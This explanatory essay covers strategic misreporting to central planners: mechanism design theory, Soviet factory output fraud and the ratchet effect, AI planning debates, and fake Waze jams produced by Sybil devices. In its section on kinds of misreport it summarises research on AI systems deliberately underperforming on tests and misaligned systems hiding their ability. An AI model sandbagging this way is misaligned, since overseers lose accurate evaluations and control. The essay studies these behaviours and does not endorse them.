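# Strategic misreporting by users and their AI agents to a central AI planner

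## What a central planner must be told, and why a false report can pay

A central planner is a system, human or AI, that collects reports from many participants and decides who gets or does what. Examples include a ministry that sets quotas for factories, software that sends ride-hailing drivers to passengers, and a scheduler that divides a university's computers among its research groups. Their decisions depend on what economists call private information, which is what a participant knows about its own wants, costs or abilities but the planner cannot observe. The ministry does not know how much a factory could make if it tried, and the scheduler cannot look up how badly somebody needs a result by Friday. The planner therefore has to ask the participants, who care about what it does with their answers.

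Mechanism design, the field that studies this problem, grew partly out of an argument about socialism. Roger Myerson recounts in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) that price theory could show that free markets do well under certain conditions, but could not show that a command economy would do worse. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that one should compare institutions by how well they communicate information scattered among many people. Leonid Hurwicz expressed that idea mathematically. In his formulation, described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), participants send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

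That rule is the mechanism, and it may include payments. The messages are reports. A report can be anything a participant tells or shows the planner, such as a stated goal, a location trace from a phone, or the fact of being online. A misreport is a false report that somebody chooses because they expect to benefit from it. Hurwicz's first version, in 1960, did not address misreporting; he added incentives in 1972.

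### One slot and two users

Suppose the planner has one hour on a machine to allocate. The hour is worth 8 to Ana and 5 to Ben, in whatever currency they use. The planner aims to give it to whoever values it more, but each person's value is known only to that person.

Suppose the planner gives the slot for free to whoever reports the higher value. Ben loses nothing by claiming 50, and Ana then has a strong reason to claim 500. Soon the reports no longer show how much each of them values the slot, and it goes to whoever exaggerates more.

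Charging the winner their own stated value gives people a reason to understate it instead of overstating it. If Ana says 8 and wins, she pays 8 and gains nothing, so she wants to say a lower number that still beats Ben's. She would like to say 5.01, but she doesn't know what Ben will say, and he is understating his value too. If she goes too low, Ben gets the slot.

Now suppose the higher stated value wins and the winner pays the other person's stated value. Ana says 8, wins, pays 5 and comes out 3 ahead. Saying 6 or 80 would change nothing, because she pays Ben's number. Saying less than 5 would lose her a slot she wanted at that price. Ben can win only by claiming more than 8, and then he would pay 8 for something worth 5 to him. Neither can do better than by telling the truth. The computer scientist Noam Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares the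 same three payment rules and proves the general case for the last of them, the second-price auction that William Vickrey published in 1961. A participant's report decides whether they win but doesn't affect the price they face, so their best report is their true value, which wins exactly when the price is below it.

A mechanism is strategyproof if truth is a participant's best report whatever the others report. It is incentive compatible, a weaker property, if truth is a participant's best report as long as the others are truthful too. (Hurwicz and Nisan use "incentive compatible" for the stronger property, while Myerson uses it for the weaker one.) The second-price rule is strategyproof, since Ana didn't need to guess what Ben would do. The computer scientist David Parkes, in *Five AI Challenges in Strategyproof Computing*, regards this as the main practical attraction, because users need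 not model one another's behavior and can treat a shared resource as if it were their own.

### The general rule for planners that can charge

Most planners have more to decide than one slot. The second-price rule extends to them as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each participant $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every possible outcome $a$. The planner chooses the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total reported value. Participant $i$ then pays

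$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the highest total stated value that everyone else could get if $i$ were absent, and the second is the total they get with $i$ present. So each participant pays for the harm their presence does to the others. In the slot example, Ben would get the slot if Ana were absent, so she pays 5 − 0 = 5. Ana gets the slot whether or not Ben is present, so he pays 8 − 8 = 0. If there were ten identical slots and each participant could get only one, the ten winners would each pay the eleventh-highest stated value.

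Reporting truthfully is best for $i$. The net benefit to $i$ is the true value of $a^*$ to $i$ minus the payment. This equals $i$'s true value plus everyone else's reported value, minus a term that $i$'s report cannot affect. When $i$ tells the truth, the planner maximizes the sum of the first two terms. A false report makes the planner maximize something else, which can lower $i$'s net benefit but cannot raise it.

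This result depends on conditions that real planners often fail to meet. Participants must be able to pay, and must care only about the value they receive minus the price they pay. Each must know what an outcome is worth to them without needing to know what the others know. Even then, the payments may not match the cost. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and is worth 6, 5 and 3 to three people. The total value is 14, so the planner builds it. Each person pays the part of the cost not covered by the bridge's value to the other two. The first pays 10 − 8 = 2, the second pays 10 − 9 = 1, and the third pays nothing, because the bridge is worth 11 to the other two. The planner collects only 3 towards the cost of 10. In other settings VCG collects a surplus, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that sharing it among the participants destroys their reason to be truthful.

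The planner must also find the best outcome, not merely a good one. This condition matters a lot for software because planning problems are often too hard to solve exactly. *Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning*, by van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang, explains what goes wrong when a planner charges VCG payments on top of an approximate solution. Each participant's payoff still rises with the plan's total value, so a participant who can see that the planner is about to miss a better plan may gain by lying to steer it there. Approximate planners avoid this problem if they fix a restricted menu of plans in advance and always pick the best plan on the menu.

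A cleverer payment rule can't avoid these problems if participants may value the outcomes in any way at all. Nisan states a theorem by Kevin Roberts for this case: with three or more possible outcomes, every strategyproof mechanism is a version of VCG that may give some people or some outcomes extra weight. The planner has more choice when each participant either wins or loses and puts a single value on winning. It can then use any rule under which raising your stated value never turns a win into a loss, provided that losers pay nothing and each winner pays the lowest stated value that would still have won.

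### The revelation principle

The revelation principle justifies considering only direct mechanisms, in which the planner simply asks each participant for their private information. Other mechanisms might use haggling, several rounds of bidding or a complicated questionnaire. For any equilibrium of any such mechanism, meaning a pattern of behavior in which nobody gains by changing their own conduct alone, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism that produces the same outcome. If the behavior in the original mechanism was best for each participant whatever the others did, the direct mechanism is also strategyproof.

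The proof constructs a planner that promises to work out the message, true or false, that each person would have sent in the original mechanism, and to send it for them. If someone could gain by lying to this planner, they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original mechanism, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

The pay-your-own-bid auction is an example. Suppose Ana's and Ben's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, as Nisan calculates, each bids half their value. So the planner could ask each of them for their value and promise to enter half of it as their bid. Truth is now Ana's best report if all she knows is that Ben will be truthful, but it isn't her best report in every case. If her value is 0.8 and she finds out that Ben will report 0.2, she should report 0.21 and pay about 0.1, because the truth would cost her 0.4.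 The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible but not strategyproof, and a leak of Ben's report is enough to give Ana a reason to misreport.

The principle mostly helps a planner's designer rule out what cannot be done. If no truthful rule can achieve a goal, no rule can, so the designer need only search among the truthful ones. Myerson gives an example with a seller, to whom an object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars, and a buyer, to whom it is worth either 100 or 20, all equally likely. A mediator who asks for both values and splits the difference gives the seller a reason to lie, because a seller with value 0 expects a profit of 30 dollars from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. Among plans that treat the two sides alike, the best one that keeps both honest must still call off a trade that would have helped both in one of every twelve cases overall. These lost trades are needed to keep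 both sides honest, and no bargaining procedure can avoid them. Even under this plan, the two must report in confidence, since a seller with value 0 who first learned that the buyer's value was 100 would go back to lying.

The principle has limits. It guarantees that the truthful equilibrium exists, but worse equilibria may exist too. The planner must also know the equilibrium it is supposed to simulate, which may be impossible to compute in practice. And participants must believe that the planner will follow its published rule. In Parkes's example, bidders in a second-price auction who think the auctioneer might charge winners their own bids will bid below their true values, as they would in a first-price auction.

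### Planners that cannot charge

Many planners have no prices to use. A navigation app does not charge drivers for taking the faster road, and a public clinic may not be allowed to sell its earliest appointments.

In the slot example without payments, if one report won Ana the slot and another lost it, she would always send the winning one, whatever the slot was worth to her. So under a strategyproof rule, her report can't affect whether she wins, and the same is true for Ben. If the planner always gives the slot to one of them, Ben wins exactly when Ana loses, so neither report can affect who gets it. The planner can then use only a fixed order of priority or a coin toss. The coin toss yields 6.5 on average, compared with 8 under the second-price rule.

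The general result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that pick one outcome from the participants' rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can result and participants may hold any ranking, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one participant, fixed in advance, always gets their favorite outcome. Allan Gibbard proved this for voting in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite reached it independently two years later. Van der Krogt and colleagues conclude that without payments or limits on what participants may want, the only truthful planner is one that serves a single participant.

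Relaxing any of the theorem's conditions is a possible way around it. With only two outcomes, majority vote is strategyproof. Chance offers limited help, because a strategyproof lottery that never picks an outcome when everyone prefers some other one must amount to drawing a dictator at random. The most useful approach is to restrict the preferences people can have. When pupils are assigned to schools, each cares only about their own place, which rules out most of the rankings the theorem requires to be possible. A procedure called deferred acceptance then makes an honest ranking of schools each pupil's best report, without using money. Payments also restrict preferences in a sense, because they let the planner assume that everyone would rather pay less.

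Strategyproof rules don't guarantee truthful reports, because people may not notice that honesty is their best policy. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of language-model agents in auctions and school matching, cites research in which human participants often misreported even under such rules.

### Four kinds of misreport

Most of the lies so far have been about what people want, as when Ben says 50 but means 5. VCG and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem mainly concern this kind of misreport, and VCG solves the problem completely if the planner can charge people.

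False statements of fact, such as a driver reporting a jam on a clear road or a haulier claiming a truck it does not own, are harder to handle for two reasons. First, such facts change what an outcome is worth to other people. The standard results assume that each participant's value depends only on what that participant knows, and Nisan notes that most of them stop holding when values are interdependent. Second, the planner may build a plan on the claim and pay out before the plan fails. Van der Krogt and colleagues prove that VCG does not prevent this, even when the planner always finds the best plan. Under VCG, a participant can earn money for helping others reach their goals. In their worst case, no goal is attainable, but one participant claims an ability that would make all of them attainable. It collects a payment equal to the value of everyone's goals and then fails to deliver.

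The proposed repair is a deposit, which the planner returns only if the participant's part of the plan succeeds. This works in theory, but each participant must deposit as much as all the participants' goals are worth together, and a smaller deposit provably fails in the worst case. A single haulier, let alone a ride-hailing driver, probably couldn't post that much. The alternative is verification, which means checking the report against evidence the reporter does not control.

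Participants may also do the reverse and hide supply or ability, as when a factory conceals a machine or a driver who could work stays offline. VCG handles this case better. A plan built from fewer resources cannot be worth more in total than one built from all of them, and VCG payments make each participant's payoff move with that total, so hiding something brings no gain. A planner that pays in some other way may well reward concealment.

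Ability is also easier to hide than to fake. A strong chess player, for example, can lose on purpose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build this asymmetry into the theory, with AI systems that underperform on tests as their main example. In their model, a participant can pass itself off as another type only if it could pass every test that type can pass. They prove a version of the revelation principle for this setting, in which the planner asks participants to report honestly and then to carry out an action. The planner's rule has to deter a double deviation, where a participant first understates its ability and then disobeys the resulting instruction.

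What the planner can achieve depends on who is hiding information. In one stylized model, an AI system may pursue aims somewhat different from its designer's. If the more capable systems are also better aligned, the designer does as well as if it knew everything. Asking them for information is useless if the more capable systems are worse aligned, and the designer can then do no better than offer every system the same set of permitted actions.

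Finally, a participant can invent other participants. Someone might open five accounts, or run a hundred phones, and present them to the planner as separate people. Computer scientists call these Sybil identities. The theorems above assume a fixed list of participants, so they don't protect against this attack, and VCG can fail under it even though it works against a lone liar. The theorems also don't cover real people who coordinate their reports, such as two drivers, because "strategyproof" means only that no single participant gains by misreporting alone.

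### When an agent does the reporting

Increasingly, a proxy agent, often a language model, takes the user's instructions and does the bidding, ranking or booking, so the user doesn't deal with the planner directly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes markets in which such agents negotiate and make allocation decisions for people. There are now two reports instead of one, from the user to the agent and from the agent to the planner, and either can be false.

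A strategyproof rule gives an agent that serves its user well a reason to pass the user's values to the planner unaltered, but it does not by itself give the user a reason to be honest with the agent. Suppose the planner uses the second-price rule for its one slot, and Ana's agent cautiously bids only 60 percent of whatever value she names. If she truthfully says 8, the agent bids 4.8 and loses to Ben's bid of 5. If she says 10, the agent bids 6 and she gets the slot for 5, so she gains by lying to her agent even though the planner's rule is still strategyproof.

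Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calls this arrangement a "delegation stack" and gives the exact condition under which users should be honest with their agents. Telling the agent the truth is best exactly when the truth leads it to act at least as well for the user as any other report would. The planner in the proof of the revelation principle meets this condition because it can be trusted to make whatever false report each person would have made themselves.

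## Soviet factories reporting their capacity to the state planners

In the Soviet economy, the central planner was a hierarchy of officials. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities. Planning officials turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories and farms. To set sensible quotas, officials had to know what each factory could make and what supplies it needed, and the factory's managers knew this best.

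Managers had good reason to underreport capacity, because their pay and careers depended on output relative to the quota. A director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases far more, according to a 1957 study by Joseph Berliner cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010). A director could protect that bonus by producing more, or by persuading the ministry that the factory couldn't produce much. The economist Martin Weitzman notes in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976) that planners would typically need expert assessors to check such claims, and that even then the two sides would bicker over the standards.

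Managers also had reason to ask for more inputs than they needed, because supplies often failed to arrive and the ministry might raise a quota without warning. Harrison describes hidden reserves of equipment, materials, land and labor as the manager's first protection against both. Managers had to hide these reserves because planners would put any they found to use. A textile factory near Vladimir met its 1952 plan with equipment that was not in the plan, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land to make its yields look higher. Few such cases reached the investigators, perhaps because the reserves usually protected managers as intended.

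The planners could not drop the quotas and pay for whatever the factories produced, because factories used one another's output and somebody had to know in advance roughly how much steel or cloth there would be. Weitzman writes that too little of these intermediate goods can be a disaster, while any excess is practically worthless. A factory that promises 80 units and delivers 100 therefore still does some damage, since nobody has arranged to use the other 20.

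### False output figures

Factories also reported their output at the end of each month or year, and here they had an incentive to overstate rather than understate. Russians called the fictional goods in these reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied them in the once-secret records of the courts and of the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. After a secret decree of July 1946 ordered a crackdown, courts held 160 trials by the following June. The commission's files contain 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that investigators considered proven. Where the records give the size of the fraud as a share of the plan, it averaged 25 percent in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases.

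These averages probably overstate the size of the typical lie. The records cover only detected frauds, and officials may well have picked out the more serious ones. Soviet emigrants told earlier researchers that small falsifications were routine and large ones rare and dangerous. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of enterprises, so 88 cases in twenty years must be a tiny fraction of the total.

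The party files describe a tank factory in Chelyabinsk that told Moscow on August 31, 1943 that it had met its August plan, but didn't finish the August tanks until September 15. At the end of September it was 44 percent short of that month's plan, and on October 2 it reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of it. The provincial party leaders knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and its workers, who knew it didn't deserve the prize, began to grumble.

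Customers could have exposed this sort of lie, since they knew whether the goods had arrived, but they often joined in. In November 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes. The local procurement office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons anyway and paid them 680,000 rubles, on the understanding that they would deliver in spring or buy the potatoes back at the retail price. By spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they paid back 1.4 million rubles. The records showed that the farms had met their plan and that the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. In fact, the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers of eastern Ukraine went hungry.

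Local party and government leaders were supposed to stop such schemes but sometimes organized them, because their own reputations depended on the same plans. Penalties were light except during occasional crackdowns. Four out of five party cases ended in a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, and Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. The Soviet state had many inspectors, but much of the evidence they needed was held by people who benefited from the false reports.

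Some officials overstated capacity instead. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption, and Aleksei Larionov, party secretary of Riazan province, built his career on promises of enormous deliveries. He gained credit for these promises long before anyone could compare them with the meat delivered. The province slaughtered breeding stock, counted some meat twice and counted future deliveries as already made. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

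### A bonus for an honest target

In 1971 the Soviet government began introducing a bonus rule intended to draw out ambitious but realistic targets. Weitzman describes three stages. The planners first give the factory a tentative target and a bonus fund for meeting it. The factory then names its own target, and its planned bonus rises or falls by $\beta$ for each unit above or below the tentative one. At the end of the period, each unit produced above the factory's own target earns $\alpha$, and each unit short of it costs $\gamma$. The rule works only if $\alpha < \beta < \gamma$. Official standards put $\alpha$ at least 30 percent below $\beta$, and $\gamma$ at least 30 percent above it.

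Let $\hat{y}$ be the target the factory names and $y$ its output. Apart from a fixed sum that the factory cannot change that year, the bonus is

$$B = \begin{cases} \beta\hat{y} + \alpha(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y}, \\ \beta\hat{y} - \gamma(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the rates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the factory knows it can make exactly 100. The table compares this rule with a version of the old one. In that version, the factory receives 24 for meeting its target, whatever the target is, and the rates for going over and falling short are the same as in this rule.

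| Target | Bonus under the old rule | Bonus under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 | 24 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 |
| 100 | 24 | 30 |
| 120 | 24 − 0.5 × 20 = 14 | 36 − 0.5 × 20 = 26 |

Under the old rule, the factory wants the lowest target it can get. Under the new rule, if it understates its capacity by one unit, it earns 0.2 on that unit instead of 0.3, and if it overstates by one unit, it earns an extra 0.3 but loses 0.5, so it does best by reporting 100. Its bonus depends only on its own target and output, so within a single year the rule is strategyproof for a factory that is sure how much it can make.

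Few factories are sure. Suppose the factory considers raising its target by one unit when output is uncertain. If output turns out to be high enough, the factory gains $\beta - \alpha$, because it earns the higher rate on a unit it would have made anyway. If output falls short, it loses $\gamma - \beta$. A factory that maximizes its expected bonus raises the target until these balance:

$$P(y \ge \hat{y})\,(\beta-\alpha) = P(y < \hat{y})\,(\gamma-\beta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(y \ge \hat{y}) = \frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}.$$

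With the rates above, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, so the factory names a target that it expects to meet two times in three. If its output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 85 and 115, it reports 95, below its average of 100. Planners who know the rates know how cautious this report is. They could get the median instead by setting $\beta$ halfway between the other two rates. A manager who dislikes risk will name an even lower target, and the planners can't tell how much lower unless they know how much the manager dislikes risk.

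Weitzman also works out that the rates $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ should be proportional, respectively, to the value of a promised unit, the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly and the cost of an unexpected shortage of one unit. Raw materials would then have a high $\gamma$, because a shortage of them affects every producer downstream. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed how to set the rates.

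The rule does not prevent two of the misreports described above. It takes the factory's inputs as given, although a manager who obtains extra machines can promise more, produce more and collect a larger bonus. It also assumes that the planners can see the true output. A factory that promises 120, makes 100 and records 120 without being caught collects 36, which is more than it would collect by reporting honestly.

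### The ratchet

Another weakness is that the calculation covers only one year. Planners use past performance to set future targets, so a factory that shows what it can do will face a harder target later. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models this with an explicit rule linking performance to later targets, under which a manager weighs a higher reward now against harder targets later.

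A simple version shows how strong this effect can be. Let each unit above the target earn a bonus $b$, and let the planner raise the next target by a share $s$ of the amount by which output beat this one. An extra unit this year earns $b$ now. It also raises next year's target by $s$, the following year's by $s(1-s)$, and so on. If the manager discounts the future at an interest rate $r$, those later losses are worth $bs/(r+s)$ today, and the extra unit is really worth

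$$b - \frac{bs}{r+s} = b\,\frac{r}{r+s}.$$

If the planner closes half the gap each year and the interest rate is 10 percent, the manager keeps a sixth of the bonus.

The new Soviet rule has the same problem. Suppose the factory that can make 100 has a tentative target of 80 and a fund of 24, which gives the same bonuses as in the table. Making the last 20 units takes effort that the manager would pay 4 to avoid. An honest manager names 100, makes 100 and ends the first year with 30 − 4 = 26. A manager who names 80 and makes 80 ends it with 24, so the honest manager does better that year. Now suppose the planners respond to the honest report by raising the tentative target to 100 and leaving the fund at 24. The honest manager then gets 24 − 4 = 20 a year, while the one who held back still gets 24. The honest manager is behind by the end of the second year and falls another 4 behind every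 year after that.

To escape the ratchet, the manager has to hold production down as well as understate capacity, since the planners will see the output. The economy therefore loses the 20 units.

The reform's designers tried to limit this by fixing targets and rates for a whole five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem considerably less acute, though it did not remove it. The instructions had vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. A manager also had more reason to hold back as the next five-year plan approached.

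It is hard for a planner to keep a promise not to use what it has learned about a firm. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, point out that Weitzman's 1980 model assumes the planner commits in advance to a way of revising targets, which real planners mostly don't do. In their own model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and the planner sets new terms for the second of two periods using what it learned in the first. If a firm has revealed high productivity, the new terms leave it only the minimum profit needed to keep it operating. To avoid this, a high-productivity firm may produce as little in the first period as a low-productivity firm would.

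The planner can respond by paying a larger first-period bonus than would be best if there were only one period, so that a strong firm gives up more by pretending to be weak. Sometimes the planner does even better by setting terms so harsh that weak firms stop producing, because strong firms can then no longer pass for weak ones. Freixas and colleagues report that firms may hide information under both the old and the new Soviet rules. The revelation principle does not apply here because this planner cannot commit to a rule for using the firms' reports.

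The archives contain a small piece of evidence for the ratchet. In the 16 cases of invented output where Harrison could see the level of fulfillment claimed, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9. Bonuses for beating the plan were generous, so managers who were already risking prosecution for a false report had a reason to claim much more, but they took care not to look too productive. Harrison connects this with Weitzman's 1980 model, in which it pays to stop at the target.

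There is less direct evidence on how the 1971 rule worked. In 1976 there were only scattered reports, some of them about enterprises that had trouble understanding the rule. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that letting factories name their own targets did not work in practice, and attributes the failure to the ratchet.

The effect also occurs outside socialist economies. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies going back to 1931 that document workers restricting their output. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, produced the effect in an experiment on performance pay and found that competition in the labor market almost eliminated it. That makes sense if workers can take their proven ability elsewhere when their employer raises the requirements, whereas a Soviet factory had no other planner to go to.

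### Whether AI makes planning workable

Economists have revived the old argument about central planning by asking whether AI could do what the Soviet planners could not. The argument involves two separate problems. Hayek's knowledge problem is that the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, change constantly and are often hard to put into words. This problem would remain even if everyone were honest. Hurwicz's incentive problem is that people who can state the facts may gain by misreporting them, as when a manager who knows the factory can make 100 units says it can make 80.

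Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. First, it turns local knowledge into information that a headquarters can store and copy. Hayek's shopkeeper knew things about customers and stock that no distant executive could, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn much of this from detailed sales data. Second, AI lets a central decision-maker process far more information at once.

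Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Each manager can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Managers who own their café invest more, because they would still have it if they broke with headquarters. If managers can't transfer their local knowledge, headquarters gains nothing extra by owning the café's ovens, so the managers should own them. If AI can extract the knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens and coordinate the cafés.

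With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if $m > 1 + 3a$, where $m$ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of an investment and $a$ is the share of its uncoordinated value that a manager could realize alone. With $N$ managers and a headquarters that can process only $K$ cafés, the condition becomes

$$m > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,a\right).$$

For ten cafés and $a = 0.1$, a headquarters that can handle five of them needs coordination to multiply values by more than 2.24. If AI allows it to handle all ten, the threshold falls to 1.12. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local because of rare situations with little data, delays in communication, or laws that require a human in charge. They expect rare situations to matter less over time.

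Their argument is about the knowledge problem. Incentives to invest effort play a large part in the model, but nobody in it files a false report. Misaligned incentives in communication come up only in passing, as one reason messages between people are imprecise. So the model doesn't explain why a manager would help headquarters extract the knowledge that gives the manager a strong position.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made two objections to "AI socialism" in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. The first is that a model trained on existing data would miss much of what matters. Hayek was thinking of knowledge that by its nature cannot enter into statistics, and of information that markets create as they adapt to change. The second is about power. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain, so miscalculation did not cause the Ukrainian famine of the early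 1930s. The problem was the planner's aims, and more honest reports from the villages would have made it worse. Acemoglu does not discuss people who misreport to the planner.

In a later reply on the blog Knowledge Problem, Lynne Kiesling summarizes a 2026 paper she wrote with Brennan McDavid and David Chassin about households whose AI agents buy electricity and schedule car charging. She argues that such agents move the knowledge problem into the relationship between the user and the agent. People often can't state what they want in advance, and find out only when they see what the agent has done. This is mostly Hayek's problem, with an added incentive problem if the agent's aims differ from the user's. Her argument leaves open whether the household or its agent would tell a central planner the truth.

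*How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht 2023) separates the problems of knowledge and incentives most clearly. Albrecht uses Hurwicz's measure of the information a system needs, roughly the number of separate messages that participants must exchange. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that no system with efficient outcomes needs fewer messages than a competitive market, and James Jordan proved in 1982 that no other system matches it. Faster computers cannot change that comparison, though they may make the extra messages easy enough to handle that the difference doesn't matter. Albrecht writes that "no amount of computing power fixes incentives" and gives the example of a road whose users pay whatever they say it is worth to them, and so say they don't care about it.

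This is right about reports. The planner in his example needs a different payment rule, such as VCG, which a faster computer won't supply. But AI can sometimes make the report unnecessary. Walmart's headquarters doesn't ask its store managers what sold, because the tills record it. If Moscow had been able to use satellites to count the tanks leaving Chelyabinsk, the director could not have claimed 100.3 percent. In such cases AI provides verification, which is relevant to Hurwicz's problem.

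This kind of verification works much better for output than for capacity. If a factory could produce 100 but holds production at 80, its sensors would accurately record 80. The planner would have to infer the factory's capacity from its machines, its staff and the performance of similar factories, and the manager would have every reason to make those look worse too.

Better data may also strengthen the ratchet effect by letting the planner adjust targets more often. In the simple model above, a manager whose target moved halfway toward actual output once a year kept a sixth of the bonus for an extra unit. If an AI planner made the same adjustment every month, the manager would keep less than 2 percent.

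## False traffic jams on navigation apps

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze are central planners that mostly measure traffic instead of asking drivers about it. They calculate how fast cars are moving from the positions that drivers' phones transmit. Unlike Walmart, which owns the tills that record its sales, the apps rely on phones that belong to the drivers, who can make them transmit false positions.

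Few drivers have a reason to fake their location to a navigation app. Somebody stuck on a highway gains nothing by pretending to be elsewhere, and reporting truthfully takes no effort because the phone sends its location automatically. People who want fewer cars on a particular road do have a reason, because the app will send other drivers another way if it shows a jam there.

### How phone locations become routes

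The app matches each phone to a stretch of road, combines the phones' speeds to estimate the travel time on that stretch, and adds up the times along each possible route. It recommends the quickest route and repeats the calculation during the trip. Waze switches a driver to a detour when its estimated time falls below that of the current route. So a falsely low speed on one street pushes traffic onto others.

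Phones on the same street may disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, a 2016 paper from the mobile computing conference MobiSys, worked out by experiment how Waze combined their speeds. If $N_1$ cars in the larger group travel at speed $S_1$, the smaller group has $N_2$ cars, and $\bar{S}$ is the plain average over all of them, the estimate was

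$$\frac{N_1 S_1 + N_2 \bar{S}}{N_1 + N_2}.$$

Suppose three phones on a highway report 65 miles per hour and one reports 10. The plain average is 51, but the estimate is 62. If three phones report 10 and one reports 65, the average is 24 and the estimate is 13, well below the 40 miles per hour under which Waze marked a highway as congested. The rule moves the estimate toward the majority, so it reduces the effect of a lone liar, but also that of a lone honest driver among liars.

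Users can also tap a button to report a crash, a speed trap or a closed road. Passing drivers can thank the reporter or say that the obstacle is not there. In the MobiSys experiments, a false report lasted about half an hour, and two "not there" responses in a row removed it. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) found that obstacle reports had no effect on Waze's routes. The app displayed the obstacle and left the driver to decide how to respond. The researchers didn't test reports of closed roads because the risk to real drivers was too great.

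### Residents who reported false crashes

In 2014 people living near Interstate 405 in Los Angeles found their streets full of commuters whom Waze had sent there to save about five minutes. Some residents said they would report fake crashes and jams to keep the cars away. An Associated Press story by Rogers (2014), *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, quotes several angry residents. None would admit to filing false reports, but most said they had heard of somebody else who had. The traffic continued, and Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, said false reports could not work in a city with millions of users, because the next ten people to drive down the street with the app running would cancel them.

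The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, a reprint of a 2016 Washington Post story, describes a resident who admitted filing false reports. Timothy Connor lived in Takoma Park, Maryland, on a street that gained several hundred cars an hour during nearby roadworks. Every rush hour he reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage. "It didn't do much," he said, and within two weeks his reports stopped appearing on the map. Waze said that it suspended users it suspected of tampering and could tell when somebody reporting from the road was not moving.

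Mossler's explanation may be right, but a simpler one is that obstacle reports still had no effect on routes. In that case, the wrecks Connor reported could have diverted only drivers who noticed the icon and chose to turn off. Nobody counted the cars with and without his reports. The story offers better evidence that physical barriers work. When Portland, Oregon, put barrels across parts of a street it had redesigned for cyclists, the apps soon stopped sending cars through.

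### Simulated cars and a cart of phones

False locations are more powerful than false crash reports because the app uses them directly to estimate traffic speed. The first well-known demonstration came in March 2014 from the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel. According to Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"*, the doctoral student Nimrod Partush got the idea while stuck in traffic with his supervisor. He reasoned that if Waze had shown a fake jam on the coastal road before they set off, it would have sent other drivers by Route 4 and left the coastal road clear for them.

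Two undergraduates, Meital Ben Sinai and Shir Yadid, built the system. They ran the ordinary Waze app on simulated phones and gave the phones false positions on campus roads. Early attempts failed, partly because Waze measured congestion relative to a road's usual speed, and campus traffic was always slow. Eventually 15 simulated cars produced a jam on the map. Waze's recommended route across the campus changed from a 1.5-kilometer, 3-minute route to a 1.6-kilometer, 4-minute one.

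A driver who followed the app's new advice would have lost about a minute, and nobody was trying to gain anything. According to Hayadan, the false jam made drivers leave their routes. But the paper documents the changed recommendation and says only that the attack could divert real users.

Wang and colleagues replaced the simulated phones with small scripts that communicated directly with Waze's servers. One ordinary server could run 1,000 of these Sybil vehicles. When they moved slowly along a highway in rural Texas at night, Waze showed a jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test. A single vehicle was enough to create a jam on an empty road, and this held on 18 roads in five American states and British Columbia. Passing cars cancel a false jam only if there are enough of them. In one test, three slow vehicles kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes even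 though two fast ones passed every ten minutes.

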